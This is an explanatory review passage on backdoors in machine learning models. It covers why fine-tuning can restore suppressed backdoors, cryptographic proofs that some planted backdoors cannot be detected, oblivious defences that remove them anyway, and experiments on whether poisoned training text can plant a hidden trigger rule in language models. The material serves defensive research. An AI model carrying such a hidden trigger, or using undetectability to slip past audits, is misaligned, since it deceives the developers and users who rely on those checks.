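Research on unlearning has repeatedly found that brief fine-tuning can restore knowledge a model seemed to have lost, sometimes even when the new text doesn't contain that knowledge. If a backdoor returns quickly during fine-tuning, that is good evidence it was only suppressed, provided a clean model learns the same behavior more slowly. Slow recovery is less informative because the repair may have made the model harder to train in general, or the developer may have chosen a learning rate or examples that don't reactivate what remains of the backdoor.

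The comparison also requires a suitable clean model. A developer who has one from before a poisoned fine-tuning stage can usually repeat that stage without the poisoned data. A similar model from another source gives only a rough comparison, because models differ in how fast they learn.

Tests of unlearning are especially unreliable when the person repairing the model knows which test it has to pass. They can train the model to resist that test, and it may then fail when the test uses different data or learning rates. Different tests can also give conflicting results even when nobody has trained the model to pass a particular one. For instance, Pawelczyk and colleagues' noise test found traces of training data in models that did well on membership tests.

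### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Better tests might solve some of these problems, but every test has mathematical limits on what it can detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two main results about classifiers trained by a dishonest company.

The first applies to any classifier, but only if the customer can't examine its weights or code. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of its input is a valid signature and changes its answer if it is. A customer without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

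The second result holds even when the customer can examine every weight and all the training data. It covers much simpler models, which have one hidden layer and a first set of weights that is random and never trained. The company uses clean data and the agreed training method, and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from one trained honestly. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption. For another type, the proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern hidden in random data, is hard.

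Neither result covers a language model that learned a backdoor from poisoned text. Training a language model updates all its layers, and an attacker who only publishes documents doesn't control the weights or the random numbers. The 2022 paper suggests that poisoning the data would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing methods can find statistical traces of the poison.

Later work extended the proofs to more kinds of model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish these backdoored networks from honestly trained ones. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language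 Models* (2024) covers language models, but only if honest developers also scramble their finished models with a cryptographic technique that Bogdanov and colleagues describe as far from practical.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

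They illustrate the idea with a program P that adds numbers modulo n, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by n. Suppose P gives wrong answers on 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number r and calculates

P(P(x + r) + P(y − r))

If all three answers are right, the r cancels and the result is x + y. With n = 100, for example, a backdoor might make P give 9 for 3 + 4. If r is 50, the user instead asks for 3 + 50, which is 53, and 4 − 50, which is 54 modulo 100. Adding these gives 107, or 7 modulo 100. An unlucky choice of r can still lead to a wrong answer, so the user repeats the process with a new r each time and takes the most common result.

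Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to models that predict numbers when the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. Their method picks two other points on a straight line with the input, each of which looks like a random input on its own. It runs the model on both points and uses the line through the two outputs to estimate the answer for the original input. It repeats this with other pairs and takes the median estimate. The number of times the model must be run doesn't depend on how many numbers the input contains, whereas training a new model would take more examples as that number grew. The basic method magnifies small errors, so the original model must be very accurate on most inputs.

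Similar methods exist for polynomials and for certain yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. The guarantees for all of these methods require the correct answers to follow a suitable pattern and the inputs to come from a known distribution, such as one in which all inputs are equally likely. They hold regardless of how the attacker built the model, and the defender can check the model's average accuracy on random samples.

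The two sets of proofs are consistent because they concern different tasks. Detection means telling whether a model has a backdoor, or finding an input that triggers it. The repair doesn't require detection, because it produces nearly the same answers whether or not there was a backdoor. If an attacker supplied a triggered input, the user could notice that the repaired answer differed from the original one. That doesn't contradict the proof of undetectability, which concerns testers who must find such an input without the key.

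This approach doesn't currently work for language models. The right answer to a question about tax law isn't close to a linear function of the prompt, and nobody knows how to calculate it from the answers to a few random prompts. An earlier proposal in the 2022 paper adds random noise to the input and averages the results. It works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it.

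### Whether poisoned text can plant an undetectable backdoor

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) addresses the case closest to data poisoning, in which an attacker tries to teach a model a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. Kaneko proves that if the rule reaches the model only through the planted responses in the training examples, the attacker can't teach one that defenders can't feasibly work out.

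If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches the model a rule, a defender with 1,000 comparable examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker to plant.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large enough. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the easy rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models identified its triggers with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. For the hard rule, both were about 50 percent accurate, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

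The defender in these tests received correctly labelled examples, which a real defender usually lacks. In another experiment, the trigger was several strings appearing together, and the defender had to find examples by searching the backdoored model and observing its responses. This worked for up to eight strings, usually with about three times as many examples, but mostly failed with ten. The search also used the planted response, so the defender needed to know what the backdoor did.

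Kaneko's result therefore removes a possible cryptographic obstacle but doesn't make the first trigger easier to find. It also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the wording of the poisoned examples to a secret key, or who edit the weights directly. The proof therefore gives less assurance to someone who downloads a complete model from a stranger than to a developer who trained the model and worries only about poisoned web pages.
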